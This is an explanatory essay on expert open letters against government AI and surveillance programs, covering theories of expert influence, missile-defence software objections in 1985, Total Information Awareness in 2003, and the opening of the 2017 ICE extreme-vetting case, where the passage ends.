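# Expert open letters against government AI and surveillance programs: what they changed

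## How an open letter can affect a government program, and how to tell whether it did

An expert open letter is a public text that many people with relevant technical knowledge sign and address to someone with the power to decide. Computer scientists, engineers and technology workers have written such letters about government uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and surveillance since at least 1985, on subjects from missile defence to police facial recognition. Some signers want a government to drop a program. Others want a supplier (a company that builds or runs a system for a government) to give up a contract. A letter's demand is the specific act its signers ask for.

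Carin Graminius, who studied climate researchers' letters for a doctoral thesis at Lund University, *Research communication in the climate crisis* (2023), traces the open letter to the spread of newspapers in the late eighteenth century. Émile Zola published a famous one, "J'accuse", in *L'Aurore* in 1898 to win public support for a falsely accused Jewish artillery officer. Zola could rely on his fame, but most scientists aren't famous, so they use a long list of names and job titles instead.

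Several other kinds of document look much like an expert open letter. Anyone can sign a petition, and its organisers rely mainly on the number of signatures, whereas people who write an expert letter rely on who signs it. In an employee letter, a company's staff write to their own management, or to a government about the company's field. They may well be experts, but management also has to care because it depends on their work. In a non-participation pledge, the signers promise to withhold their own work, money or collaboration. A single document can be more than one of these.

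Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives an example of a pledge in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In April 2018, fifty signatories promised not to collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon announced that it would not work on such weapons. A 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons had far more signatories, about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers by the time Belfield wrote, but each name on the pledge meant that KAIST would lose a possible collaborator.

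### Three ways a letter can act

A letter can tell officials something they did not know. An agency may buy a system without having anyone on its staff who can judge whether it will work, and the vendor has little reason to raise doubts. One specialist could explain the problem in a private meeting, but the signatures add evidence that the specialist's view is common in the field. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviewed two decades of work on such networks. In one of her cases, on trade talks, governments did not speak of services as part of trade until a group of specialists persuaded them that opening services to trade would benefit the public. The group's influence waned once governments accepted the idea.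 Cross also points out that experts lose authority with officials if their policy aim comes from some motive other than their expertise. Signers take that risk when they mix an argument about error rates with a general attack on the current government.

The second possibility is a threat to withhold scarce labour. Belfield opens his paper with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that researchers can "vote with their feet" because there are too few of them. This pressure falls mostly on suppliers, since government agencies seldom employ the people who sign. The threat can be implicit, because a manager who reads a thousand engineers' names can think of resignations even if the letter doesn't mention them.

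A letter can also have an effect without persuading the person it addresses. Journalists can quote it, a legislator can read from it at a hearing, and a campaign group can cite it in a complaint. Some organisers recruit prominent signatories because they expect the names to get the letter printed in a newspaper, but they cannot control the response. Signers in Denmark and Austria wanted to discuss the climate, but Graminius records in *Open Letters and Climate Communication* (2023), an article from her thesis, that the Danish newspaper *Berlinske* answered a climate letter with an editorial calling it political debate, not research, and that the Austrian *Wiener Zeitung* turned to whether scientists should be activists.

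Each kind of influence should leave different evidence. If officials learned something from a letter, their statements should repeat its technical point. If managers worried about their workforce, their statements should mention morale, hiring or resignations. If the letter worked through the press or a legislature, headlines, hearings or a bill should appear between the letter and the decision.

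### Belfield's account of when experts prevail

Belfield surveyed activism from 2013 to 2019 among what he called the AI community, which included researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, mostly in American and European laboratories. He counted boycotts, strikes and private talks with diplomats as well as letters. His cases cover autonomous weapons, the ethics and safety of AI, and organising by employees. His most prominent example of employee organising was at Google, which announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after staff protested. He borrowed two frameworks to examine why this activism had succeeded and whether it would continue to. One, from Cross, consists of five conditions under which expert networks persuade.

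| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | His expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The issue is uncertain and salient | Favourable: the ethical and military effects of AI were new and complex | Still uncertain and salient, though the sense of crisis may fade |
| Experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Favourable: they knew top corporate and political figures, and had anticipated national positions in weapons talks | Access continues; whether experts will keep anticipating others is open |
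| "Policy field coherence": respected numbers, a technical system, and aims that fit existing institutional norms | Favourable: researchers had measured bias and error in machine-learning systems | Better data, but none on the human toll of autonomous weapons until someone deploys them |
| Experts act at an early or technocratic stage | Favourable: activism in 2015 helped set the terms of debate | Terms harden and experts must argue at later stages, though new capabilities keep posing new problems |
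| Experts are credible, and more cohesive and certain than their rivals | Fairly favourable | Unclear: the network that favours work with militaries may become the more cohesive one |

In a technocratic stage, specialists are still settling the details and ministers have not yet committed themselves in public. Cross cites Anthony Zito, who likewise concluded in a study of European acid-rain policy that experts have a better chance early on. Her claim about cohesion has less support, since she offered it as a hypothesis. There is also some tension within the list. An issue the public cares about rarely stays with specialists for long, so the publicity that gets a letter noticed can also move the decision to people who care less about technical arguments.

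The second framework treats the signers as workers. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis define bargaining power in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* as the ability to make an opponent accept an agreement on one's own terms. A side has more of this power when it would lose little without an agreement and its opponent would lose a lot. They name five economic factors that affect it, and Belfield applied each to AI workers.

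One factor is the nature of the product. A manufacturer that can stockpile goods before a strike has less to lose than one whose goods perish. Belfield thought technology companies' services were closer to perishable goods because they need constant maintenance. He added that companies that serve the general public, such as Google, have more to fear from bad publicity than companies that depend on large clients, such as the data-analysis company Palantir. Another factor is the technology of production, meaning whether a few managers and easily hired replacements could keep things running. They could not in AI laboratories, though Belfield thought this might change if the work shifted from research to routine implementation.

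General economic conditions matter mainly because they affect the supply of replacements. Estimates of the world's AI talent in the sources Belfield used ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, too wide a range for reliable forecasts. But employers were clearly short of specialists, since they paid even those with little experience $300,000 to $500,000. More graduates were on the way, which could weaken the workers' position unless demand grew just as fast.

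Belfield scored only one factor against the workers, the structure of bargaining. The larger side in a dispute can outlast the smaller one, and here the employers were very large, few workers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements kept people quiet even after they left. The last factor is commitment to collective action, or whether people will hold together when they stand to lose something by it. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful to society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general.

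Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, writing about unions and wages in the United States and Japan, concluded that information technology had been bad for workers. It had let employers spread production among subcontractors around the world, so a group that stopped work could lose the work for good. A government that loses one supplier can similarly turn to another. In his appendix, Belfield describes employees as veto players, people who must agree before anything can change. He argues that American companies would take up military AI on a large scale only if the government, the managers and the staff all agreed, and that the government and the managers seemed to have forgotten about the staff. But staff at one company cannot prevent a competitor from bidding.

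Belfield expected that after 2020 the novelty would wear off, positions would harden and the subject would become more political. "The window of influence may be shrinking, but it is unlikely to close," he wrote. He left open how the supply of AI specialists would compare with demand, and whether the community would stay cohesive once it had outgrown the small conferences where its members used to meet. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) builds on his argument and reports signs that resistance among AI workers has lessened in recent years while large AI companies have taken on more military work. That fits Belfield's forecast, but Reis relies partly on reports from outside the academic literature and does not measure the decline.

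Belfield's evidence doesn't show which of the conditions in his frameworks led to success. He studied one community, mostly in its successes, and found nearly every condition favourable, so there is too little variation to separate their effects. He mentions letters against corporate contracts with American immigration agencies as less clearly successful, but does not examine which condition was missing. Cross had complained in 2013 that research on expert networks relied too heavily on single cases.

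### Outcomes and causes

After an open letter, a government program can end, narrow, move or continue unchanged. It narrows if it loses a component or gains limits, and it moves if another body or supplier takes over the work. Whether an outcome counts as a success depends on what the signers asked for. Removing one component fully meets a demand to remove that component, but not a demand to end the program. Each outcome also needs a date, because a capability can return later under another name or with another contractor.

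A letter made a difference if, without it, the program would have lasted longer or taken another form. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the letter, so its effect has to be inferred from what it demanded, the sequence of events, what officials said or wrote, the rival explanations, and the current status of the capability. A rival explanation is any other cause that could have produced the same outcome, such as a budget cut, a lawsuit or a scandal.

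The order of events can rule out a claim that a letter led to a decision. Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty forum, agreed in late 2013 to begin considering autonomous weapons. The researchers' open letter on the subject came out in July 2015, so it cannot explain why the talks began, though it may have influenced later ones. Some AI researchers had been campaigning since early 2013 and may have contributed to the 2013 decision.

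Official statements need more careful reading. An agency may prefer crediting scientists to admitting that its software failed. To avoid encouraging more protests, a company may deny that it gave in to its staff. Internal memos written before the decision are more trustworthy than press releases issued after it. It can also be unclear whether a program changed at all. Belfield writes that KAIST, a university facing a boycott, "clarified" that it would not work on autonomous weapons, which leaves open the possibility that it had never intended to. If so, the boycott won a public commitment but did not change a program.

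An invented example shows what it takes to separate two causes. A welfare agency uses a classifier, software that sorts cases into categories, to flag benefit claims as probable fraud. On 1 March three hundred computer scientists publish a letter arguing that the classifier accuses too many honest claimants and asking the agency to drop it. On 8 March parliament cuts the agency's budget by a tenth. On 5 April the agency drops the classifier.

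The timing fits both explanations, but the agency's files might help distinguish them. If a list of possible savings from February already includes the classifier, the letter isn't the reason it was listed. If the classifier first appears on the list in mid-March, two days after a meeting about the letter, the signers have a much stronger case. The wording of the decision is also evidence. A memo that repeats the scientists' figure for false accusations suggests that the letter influenced the decision, while one that mentions only licence fees suggests that the agency was trying to save money.

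The projects the agency kept also help show whether the letter mattered. Suppose it had ten projects of similar cost and value. An agency that only wanted savings would drop the classifier about one time in ten, while an agency that wanted to end the controversy would drop it almost every time, so the choice is nearly ten times as likely if the letter mattered. The choice is much weaker evidence if the classifier was the worst of the ten projects, because an agency seeking savings would have dropped it too. It would also help to look at a neighbouring agency that had the same budget cut and used the same software but received no letter, and at the following year's budget. If the money and the classifier both return, the budget cut was probably the reason the classifier was dropped.

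The budget cut and the letter may also both have been necessary. The cut may have forced the agency to give something up, and the letter may have led it to choose the program instead of closing a regional office. In that case, the agency would have ignored the letter if its budget had not been cut. The letter may also have helped cause the cut, if members of parliament quoted it in the budget debate. A historian would then be wrong to treat the cut as a rival explanation.

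### What researchers have measured

There is little direct research on whether open letters change decisions. Graminius notes that very few scholars have studied the open letter as a form, and that no numerical data exist on how many people write them. She collected 17 letters on climate change that academics in Europe published between 2018 and 2022, and held 20 interviews with people who had started or co-written 12 of them. Some had as many as 20,000 signatures. Most received considerable attention, which she describes as fleeting.

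*Open Letters and Climate Communication* examines what writing the letters meant to the researchers, and does not try to measure any effect on policy. Their answers show how many purposes a letter can have. One scientist, frustrated at having to speak for an institution instead of personally, said of the letter, "I think we did it mostly to ourselves". The group had wanted to leave a conference feeling that they had tried their hardest. Others regarded a letter as ordinary public outreach of the kind their universities encouraged, and some came away doubting the line between science and activism. A letter that did not change policy may therefore have satisfied the people who wrote it, so the signers' own sense of success is weak evidence about what happened inside a ministry.

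Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested whether a scientist's support makes a protest more persuasive to the public. Their study was a registered report, in which a journal reviews the design before the researchers collect data. In October 2024 they showed American participants, 2,856 after exclusions, a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The article described either a legal march or a blockade with arrests, and it mentioned either no scientist, an environmental scientist who endorsed the protest, or one who took part. Participants then gave their views on drilling, the activists and environmental scientists, and decided how much of a possible $100 bonus to give to a climate group. The researchers also compared Democrats, Independents and Republicans.

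The scientist's role made no difference to views on drilling. The data were about 39 times more probable if it had no effect than if it had one. Contrary to prediction, support for the activists did not rise, and there was strong evidence against an effect on donations. The protest also did not damage trust in environmental scientists as a group. Dablander and colleagues concluded that scientists can protest without losing credibility, but may achieve less by protesting than they would like to believe.

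*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) soon challenged that last reassurance, objecting that the earlier experiment had never compared an activist scientist with one who stayed out of activism. The paper reports two such comparisons in the United States. Among 491 participants, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians scored 5.44 out of 7 for competence, against 5.65 for one who gave public lectures and talked to the media, and agreement with the scientist's message did not differ significantly. Among 636 participants, a scientist whom police had arrested at a blockade did clearly worse than one who taught and organised lectures: 6.71 against 8.15 on a ten-point scale for the credibility of the scientist's findings. Trust in the whole research field also fell slightly. Signing a letter is much more like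 writing to politicians than being arrested at a blockade, so it probably does little harm to a signer's credibility. An earlier experiment that the paper reviews is perhaps more relevant. Climate scientists gained credibility from opinion articles that gave information and suggested education campaigns, but the gain vanished when they recommended regulation. Nearly every letter about a government program makes a recommendation of that sort.

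A long list of signatures is roughly comparable to a large crowd. Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told politically interested people in Germany how many had turned out at major climate demonstrations during a national election. Those people came to think the movement was more effective, but their environmental attitudes and voting intentions didn't change. A high count may therefore encourage supporters without changing anyone's position.

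All of these experiments concern climate change, on which most people have already made up their minds, and none put a letter in front of an official. They give reason to doubt that the signers' standing alone will shift public opinion. They did not test whether a letter can influence an agency by showing that its software does not work, or a company by making it fear losing its engineers.

### The letters nobody remembers

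The open letters that people still discuss are a biased sample of all those written. Reporters return to a letter when something happened afterwards, campaigners cite their victories, and letters that got no response are forgotten. A newspaper can also refuse to print a letter, as happened to at least one Swedish climate letter, and later searches won't find it. Suppose that scientists write a hundred letters and ten of them precede a change in policy. If people remember eight of those ten but only nine of the other ninety, almost half of the remembered letters will look like successes, although only one in ten of all the letters preceded a change. Nobody keeps a register of open letters, so nobody can work out the true share.

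The choice of targets adds to the distortion. Experts tend to write about programs that are already in trouble, with sceptical legislators, poor test results or a lawsuit on the way, and some of those programs would have failed without any letter. Well-known cases can show how a letter worked in a particular dispute, but not how likely the next letter is to succeed.

Some successes also go unnoticed. If an official reads a draft letter and quietly drops a plan, there is no public dispute, and the scientists may never learn that their letter worked.

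## Two early American cases: missile-defence computing in 1985 and Total Information Awareness in 2003

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), "Star Wars". Its planners wanted sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, to destroy Soviet missiles in the few minutes while their rockets burned. The system would then attack the surviving warheads during the 20 or 30 minutes they coasted through space, and shoot down the rest just before they landed. Software would have to recognise an attack, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check what they had hit, all with very little human help.

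### Parnas's resignation

In May 1985 the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) invited the computer scientist David Parnas to join a panel on computing for battle management. The panel paid $1,000 a day, Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He resigned on 28 June and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* described him as the first scientist hired by the SDIO known to have quit. Parnas had worked on real-time software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had never before objected to defence research, so officials could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist.

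Parnas (1985) begins his case in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A beam bends slightly more under slightly more weight, so engineers can learn a good deal from a few tests about how it behaves under the loads in between. Software lacks this continuity. A tiny change in the input can send a program down an untested path, and there are far too many paths to test them all. A program with a hundred independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, and checking a billion of them every second would take some forty trillion years.

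Programmers can release software with errors in it because they can repair it in use. Parnas described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes written on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. Nobody could do this for a missile defence, because there would be no realistic trial before the war and no time for repairs during it. The designers would also have to guess what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and they could not predict which parts of the network the attack would knock out.

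Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might conceivably work the first time, but no president could know that it would, so the United States would have to keep its own missiles.

Parnas also doubted that the proposed remedies would work. Mathematicians could prove small programs correct, but the proofs he had seen covered well under 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew how to write the specification for SDI. He expected no more from the AI of the day, in which programmers questioned human experts and turned their answers into rules. They added a rule whenever they met a case that the old ones did not cover, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict. For some of SDI's tasks, such as picking out warheads among decoys in flight, he doubted that there were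 any human experts to question.

### The Eastport reply

The remaining members carried on as the Eastport Study Group. In their December 1985 report, *Summer Study 1985*, they concluded that hardware and software good enough for battle management could be developed "within the next several years". They agreed with Parnas that large programs always contain errors and that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of a war. But nobody had ever held a full-scale test of America's nuclear missiles either. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about four-fifths of those missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

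The panel therefore wanted a defence made of parts that worked mostly on their own. Groups of satellites would fight separately, and engineers would test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform. Close coordination, for instance to stop two weapons from firing at the same target, would in some cases improve performance by only about 20 per cent, which the panel thought too little to justify the extra complexity.

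The inference depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose a hundred groups each have an 80 per cent chance of working. If their failures are independent, about eighty will work, and the number will almost never fall below sixty. If the risk comes from one flaw they all share, there is a one in five chance that none will work. Satellites that run the same program share its mistakes, and a decoy that fools one will probably fool the others. Parnas had the stronger argument on this point. He had named independent failures as one of the conditions under which software can survive losing some components, and he thought SDI met none of those conditions.

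But the two sides were also judging different systems. Parnas measured the software against Reagan's promise. The panel expected early deployments only to leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed, which a defence can do even if it fails quite often. The panel also criticised the program sharply. It thought the contractor designs it had reviewed were not feasible because the software would be too complicated and impossible to test adequately, and it did not expect AI or program proofs to be sufficient.

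SDIO accepted at least some of this. Its covering memo of February 1986 agreed that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", the part that would delay everything else. Planned 1988 spending on battle management and system design rose from $564 million to $627 million from one year's plan to the next, while planned spending on SDI as a whole fell, according to figures that Hale (1987), of the Congressional Budget Office, gave to a House committee. In 1990 SDIO adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme for thousands of small interceptors that could each operate alone if necessary. It resembled the loose design that the Eastport panel had recommended, but officials justified it by saying that the large orbiting "garages" it replaced were expensive and vulnerable. Parnas, the only signatory of his letter, may have helped push the program towards simpler software, but there is little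 evidence for this.

### The campus pledge

A much larger protest began at almost the same time. In the spring of 1985, SDIO had invited academics to apply for research money and then publicised their eager response. Physics Today reported that Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright began circulating a petition among Cornell University faculty in mid-June. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the two groups then produced a joint national text, which Thomsen (2018) reprints in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*.

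The signers called a shield reliable enough to protect the American population "not technically feasible". They expected a more limited system to speed up the arms race and endanger arms-control treaties. They also feared that SDI would bring secrecy into university laboratories, and that officials would use the names of famous universities to win votes in Congress. They therefore pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the program.

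By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed nationwide. Kogut told the Los Angeles Times that they included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*).

SDIO's chief scientist, James Ionson, replied that most signers worked in fields the program did not need. A spokesman added that the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only a tenth of them. The figures came from an interested party, but they show why the threat was weak. If half of those applicants had withdrawn, SDIO would still have had five proposals for every grant. Gronlund herself conceded that many people were still willing to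 do the work. Belfield later attributed bargaining power to AI specialists, but that power depended on their being scarce, which SDIO's applicants were not.

The signers were more useful as witnesses on whether the program could work. *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*, in Physics Today, describes a poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. It found that 54 per cent thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed. Two-thirds thought it improbable that SDI could defend the whole population. Yet 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it, which the signers refused to do. Scientists at industrial and government laboratories could not easily turn down their employers' money, so in June 1986 they made a more modest demand, asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research.

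### What Congress paid

Missile-defence funding rose while the signatures were being collected. The table combines the amounts that Hale gave with the requests reported in two Los Angeles Times articles, *Senate Committee Cuts 'Star Wars' Funding* and *The Nation* (1988). The 1985 request and the 1988 grant are estimates calculated from published percentages.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon request for SDI | Congress granted | Shortfall |
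| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | about $1.8 billion | $1.4 billion | 21% |
| 1986 | $3.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 27% |
| 1987 | $4.8 billion | $3.2 billion | 33% |
| 1988 | $5.2 billion | about $3.6 billion | about 30% |
| 1989 | $4.5 billion | $3.7 billion (authorised) | 17% |

Congress never gave SDIO what it asked for. Appropriations from 1985 to 1993 averaged 29 per cent below the requests, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The scientists' pledge can't explain the 1985 cut, because Congress had voted that year's budget, a fifth below the request, before the pledge existed. The 1986 budget is even harder to credit to the pledge. In May 1985, a month before the Cornell petition, a House subcommittee agreed to give SDI $2.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in ‘Star War’ Funds Request*.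 Congress granted slightly more than that after scientists had spent the summer and autumn signing the pledge.

The 1987 budget is the best candidate for an effect, because the shortfall reached a third soon after the organisers had announced their totals in Washington. But Congress had passed a law in December 1985 setting yearly ceilings for the federal deficit, and SDI was by far the largest research program in the Pentagon's budget. Representative Norman Dicks had already argued, in the Los Angeles Times' *Program’s Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*, that SDI was a prime target for savings because SDIO had spent only 2.5 per cent of its 1985 money in the first five months of the fiscal year. Reagan also blamed domestic budget pressures when he complained about the cuts in 1988.

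The other constraint was the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned the testing and deployment of defences in space. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2008), the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty, and Senator Sam Nunn led the resistance in Congress, which largely supported research but opposed large deployments. The signers had made the same argument about treaties, but Nunn and his colleagues did not need physicists' help to understand what the treaty prohibited.

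SDI narrowed over several years as the estimated costs and technical difficulties grew. After the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush changed its goal from stopping a massive Soviet attack to protecting against limited strikes. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin renamed the organisation and announced "the end of the Star Wars era". The government had spent $30.4 billion by then, but work on missile defence continued. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, had placed a handful of interceptors in Alaska by the autumn of 2004, and had more than twenty there and in California by early 2008. These were meant for small attacks, so they are not evidence against what Parnas and the signers had said about a shield against thousands of warheads.

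The pledge probably did not change the program's budget much. The scientists may have made it harder for officials to present the shield's technical feasibility as settled, but even that is uncertain. In a CBS News and *New York Times* survey, 62 per cent of Americans thought in January 1985 that such a system could work, and 58 per cent still thought so in November.

### Total Information Awareness and the computer scientists' letter

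In 2003, computer scientists again told Congress that software could not do what a defence program required. In January 2002, four months after the 11 September attacks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Its main project, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was meant to search many government and commercial databases together for patterns that might reveal a planned terrorist attack.

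On 23 January 2003 the US public policy committee (USACM) of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee. The letter (USACM 2003) relied on the society's standing instead of a long list of names. The committee's co-chairs, Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford, doubted that TIA would prevent terrorism. They argued that because the program would cover the whole population, even a low error rate would lead to many innocent people being labelled as possible terrorists. They also warned that the combined databases would attract thieves and hostile intruders, that employees could abuse their access, and that people could not find out whether their records were correct because the searches would be secret. USACM asked for an independent review of these risks but did not ask Congress to abolish the program.

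In a column based on the letter, Simons and Spafford suggested that the government first repair the systems it already had. One federal firearms computer, for example, had been unable to link the bullets from three sniper shootings in Maryland and Georgia.

### The false-positive arithmetic

The objection about false positives applies to any search for something very rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the United States' 300 million residents are planning attacks, and that the software flags 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That would be extraordinarily good for a prediction about human behaviour.

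The software then flags 900 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, who are 0.1 per cent of the other 299,999,000. Only one flagged person in 334 is a plotter. If an investigator needed ten hours to clear each innocent person, clearing them all would take about 1,500 people working full-time for a year, and the software would still have missed 100 plotters.

In general, if *b* is the share of plotters in the population, *s* the share of plotters whom the software flags, and *f* the share of innocent people whom it flags, then the chance that a flagged person is a plotter is

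*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is one in 300,000. For half of the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall to about three in a million. Catching more of the plotters would hardly help, because even with *s* at 100 per cent, only about one flag in 300 would be right.

A defender of TIA could answer that analysts would not search everyone. If they began with 10,000 people who had some connection to known suspects, and 100 of these were plotters, the same software would flag 90 plotters and about 10 innocent people, so about nine flags in ten would be right. The arithmetic is therefore a much stronger argument against scanning a whole population than against following up leads. The defender could also propose a second test for everyone flagged in a whole-population scan. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 810 plotters and 300 innocent people.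 But two programs that read the same travel and bank records will tend to make the same mistakes, just as two satellites with the same software would.

The error rates are also hard to determine. Terrorist attacks in the United States are so rare and varied that researchers have few real examples on which to measure *s*. Parnas had made a similar complaint about missile defence, where the event that would test the software might happen only once.

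### How Congress ended the program

Other opponents reached Congress before the computer scientists did. The press discovered TIA in late 2002, and the *New York Times* columnist William Safire attacked it fiercely. On his site TeachPrivacy, the legal scholar Daniel Solove recalls a considerable public outcry, partly over a logo with the Latin for "knowledge is power". Poindexter's record added to the opposition. He had been Reagan's national security adviser, and in 1990 a jury convicted him of deceiving Congress in the Iran–Contra affair over secret arms sales, although an appeal court later overturned the verdict. On 14 January 2003, nine days before the USACM letter, a coalition wrote to congressional leaders asking them to stop TIA's development. The Center for Democracy and Technology published the letter (CDT, 2003). According to the ACLU, the signers included conservative groups such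 as the Eagle Forum as well as civil-liberties campaigners.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed an amendment to a spending bill that would limit TIA's funds and require a report on the program. The Senate had adopted the amendment by 30 January. On that day, the ACLU's *Coalition Letter to the Senate Conferees Urging Support on the Wyden Amendment* (2003) urged the negotiators for the final bill to keep it. The USACM letter was then only a week old, so it can hardly have inspired the amendment, though it may have reassured some senators that their doubts were technically sound. Congress's own researchers were interested in the false-positive problem, and a March report from the Congressional Research Service (2003) had a section called "The Problem of False Leads".

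The amendment became law in February but did not end the program. DARPA delivered its report on 20 May and renamed the program "Terrorism Information Awareness". Wyden replied in June that he remained "deeply concerned" (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Questions Defense Department in Response to “Total Information” Report*, 2003). In late July, he and another senator publicized another project from Poindexter's office, an online market where traders could have bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations and terrorist attacks. The Pentagon cancelled it within a day or so, and Poindexter resigned in August. In the defence spending law of September 2003, Congress ended TIA's funding and closed most of his office.

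The order of events suggests that the scandal was the immediate cause of the funding cutoff. Congress had known about the computer scientists' objections for six months and had let the research continue under restrictions. It cut off the money only after the futures market had embarrassed the Pentagon. But legislators were in a good position to act when the scandal came because they had already demanded reports and set limits, and the USACM letter was a small part of the campaign that had led them to do so.

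### What the intelligence agencies kept

The same law made an exception for tools to analyse foreign intelligence about terrorism. A classified annex described these tools, and Congress restricted their use to operations abroad or against people who were not American citizens. In *TIA Lives On*, published in February 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of TIA's most important components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

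The prototype meant to tie together all of TIA's search and analysis tools was renamed Basketball. Harris found a public Defense Department document showing that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004 and describing it in exactly the same words as the original TIA contract. Genoa II, software to help analysts and policy makers anticipate attacks, was renamed Topsail. The contracts were worth $19 million and $3.7 million, according to PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*. Earlier the same month, two officials had told *Newsweek*, in a passage quoted by SourceWatch, that the core of TIA survived as Topsail "minus the futures market".

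TIA ended as a public program, but part of its work moved to the NSA. This suggests that the risk of false positives was not the deciding reason Congress had acted. The prototype's new name did not change its error rate, yet it kept its funding once it was free of Poindexter, the publicity and the futures market. The comparison is complicated by the restriction to foreign targets, which addressed part of the complaint about Americans' privacy but not the doubt about whether such software could find terrorists.

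The move set back the people who had campaigned on privacy. At DARPA, Poindexter's office had published its plans and paid for research on ways to protect personal data during searches. Harris reported that this privacy work might have been cut back or dropped after the transfer. In February 2006, Wyden had to ask the chiefs of the intelligence agencies at a Senate hearing whether Poindexter's projects had moved there, according to a transcript from Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*.

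## The 2017 letter against automated "extreme vetting" of immigrants

In 2017, fourteen years after Congress cut off Total Information Awareness, another American agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), sought software that could pick out future terrorists from a very large population. ICE is the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that investigates and deports people who break immigration law. Donald Trump had promised "extreme vetting" of immigrants during his 2016 campaign, and ICE named its plan the Extreme Vetting Initiative.

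### What ICE wanted to buy

ICE presented the plan to technology companies at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia, on 18 and 19 July 2017. IBM, Deloitte, LexisNexis and Booz Allen Hamilton were among the companies that attended, according to The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump’s “Extreme Vetting” Program* (2017). ICE wanted software to estimate how likely a visa applicant was to become a "positively contributing member of society" and predict whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts after arriving. The software would draw on government databases and on anything online that did not need a password, from Facebook posts to academic websites. It would make some decisions automatically and keep checking foreign visitors throughout their stay.

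ICE said that its existing methods were slow and needed too much manual work. One of its units reviewed more than a million leads about possible visa violators each year and sent about 8,400 cases to field offices. The new contractor would have to produce at least 10,000 leads a year. ICE already had a program called PATRIOT, which compared visa applicants with government databases and returned a red or green light for an officer to review. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) explains that PATRIOT followed fixed rules, whereas the new system would have used machine learning to find which characteristics best predicted a person's value or danger to the country.

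The phrase about contributing to society came from Trump's first travel ban, an executive order of January 2017. The order that replaced it in March left the phrase out, so by July ICE was seeking software to apply a test that was no longer in the president's order.

One contractor asked whether ICE knew that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had stopped a similar FBI project about five years earlier. ICE thought a project aimed at non-citizens would meet fewer obstacles, and answered that it would continue "until someone says that we can't". In its written replies, published as Homeland Security Investigations' *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017), ICE also gave companies two weeks after the industry day to describe what they could supply.

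### The experts' argument

Fifty-four specialists in computer science, engineering, mathematics and automated decision-making wrote to Elaine Duke, the acting head of DHS, on 16 November 2017 and urged her to abandon the plan. Some worked at Google, Microsoft and leading universities.

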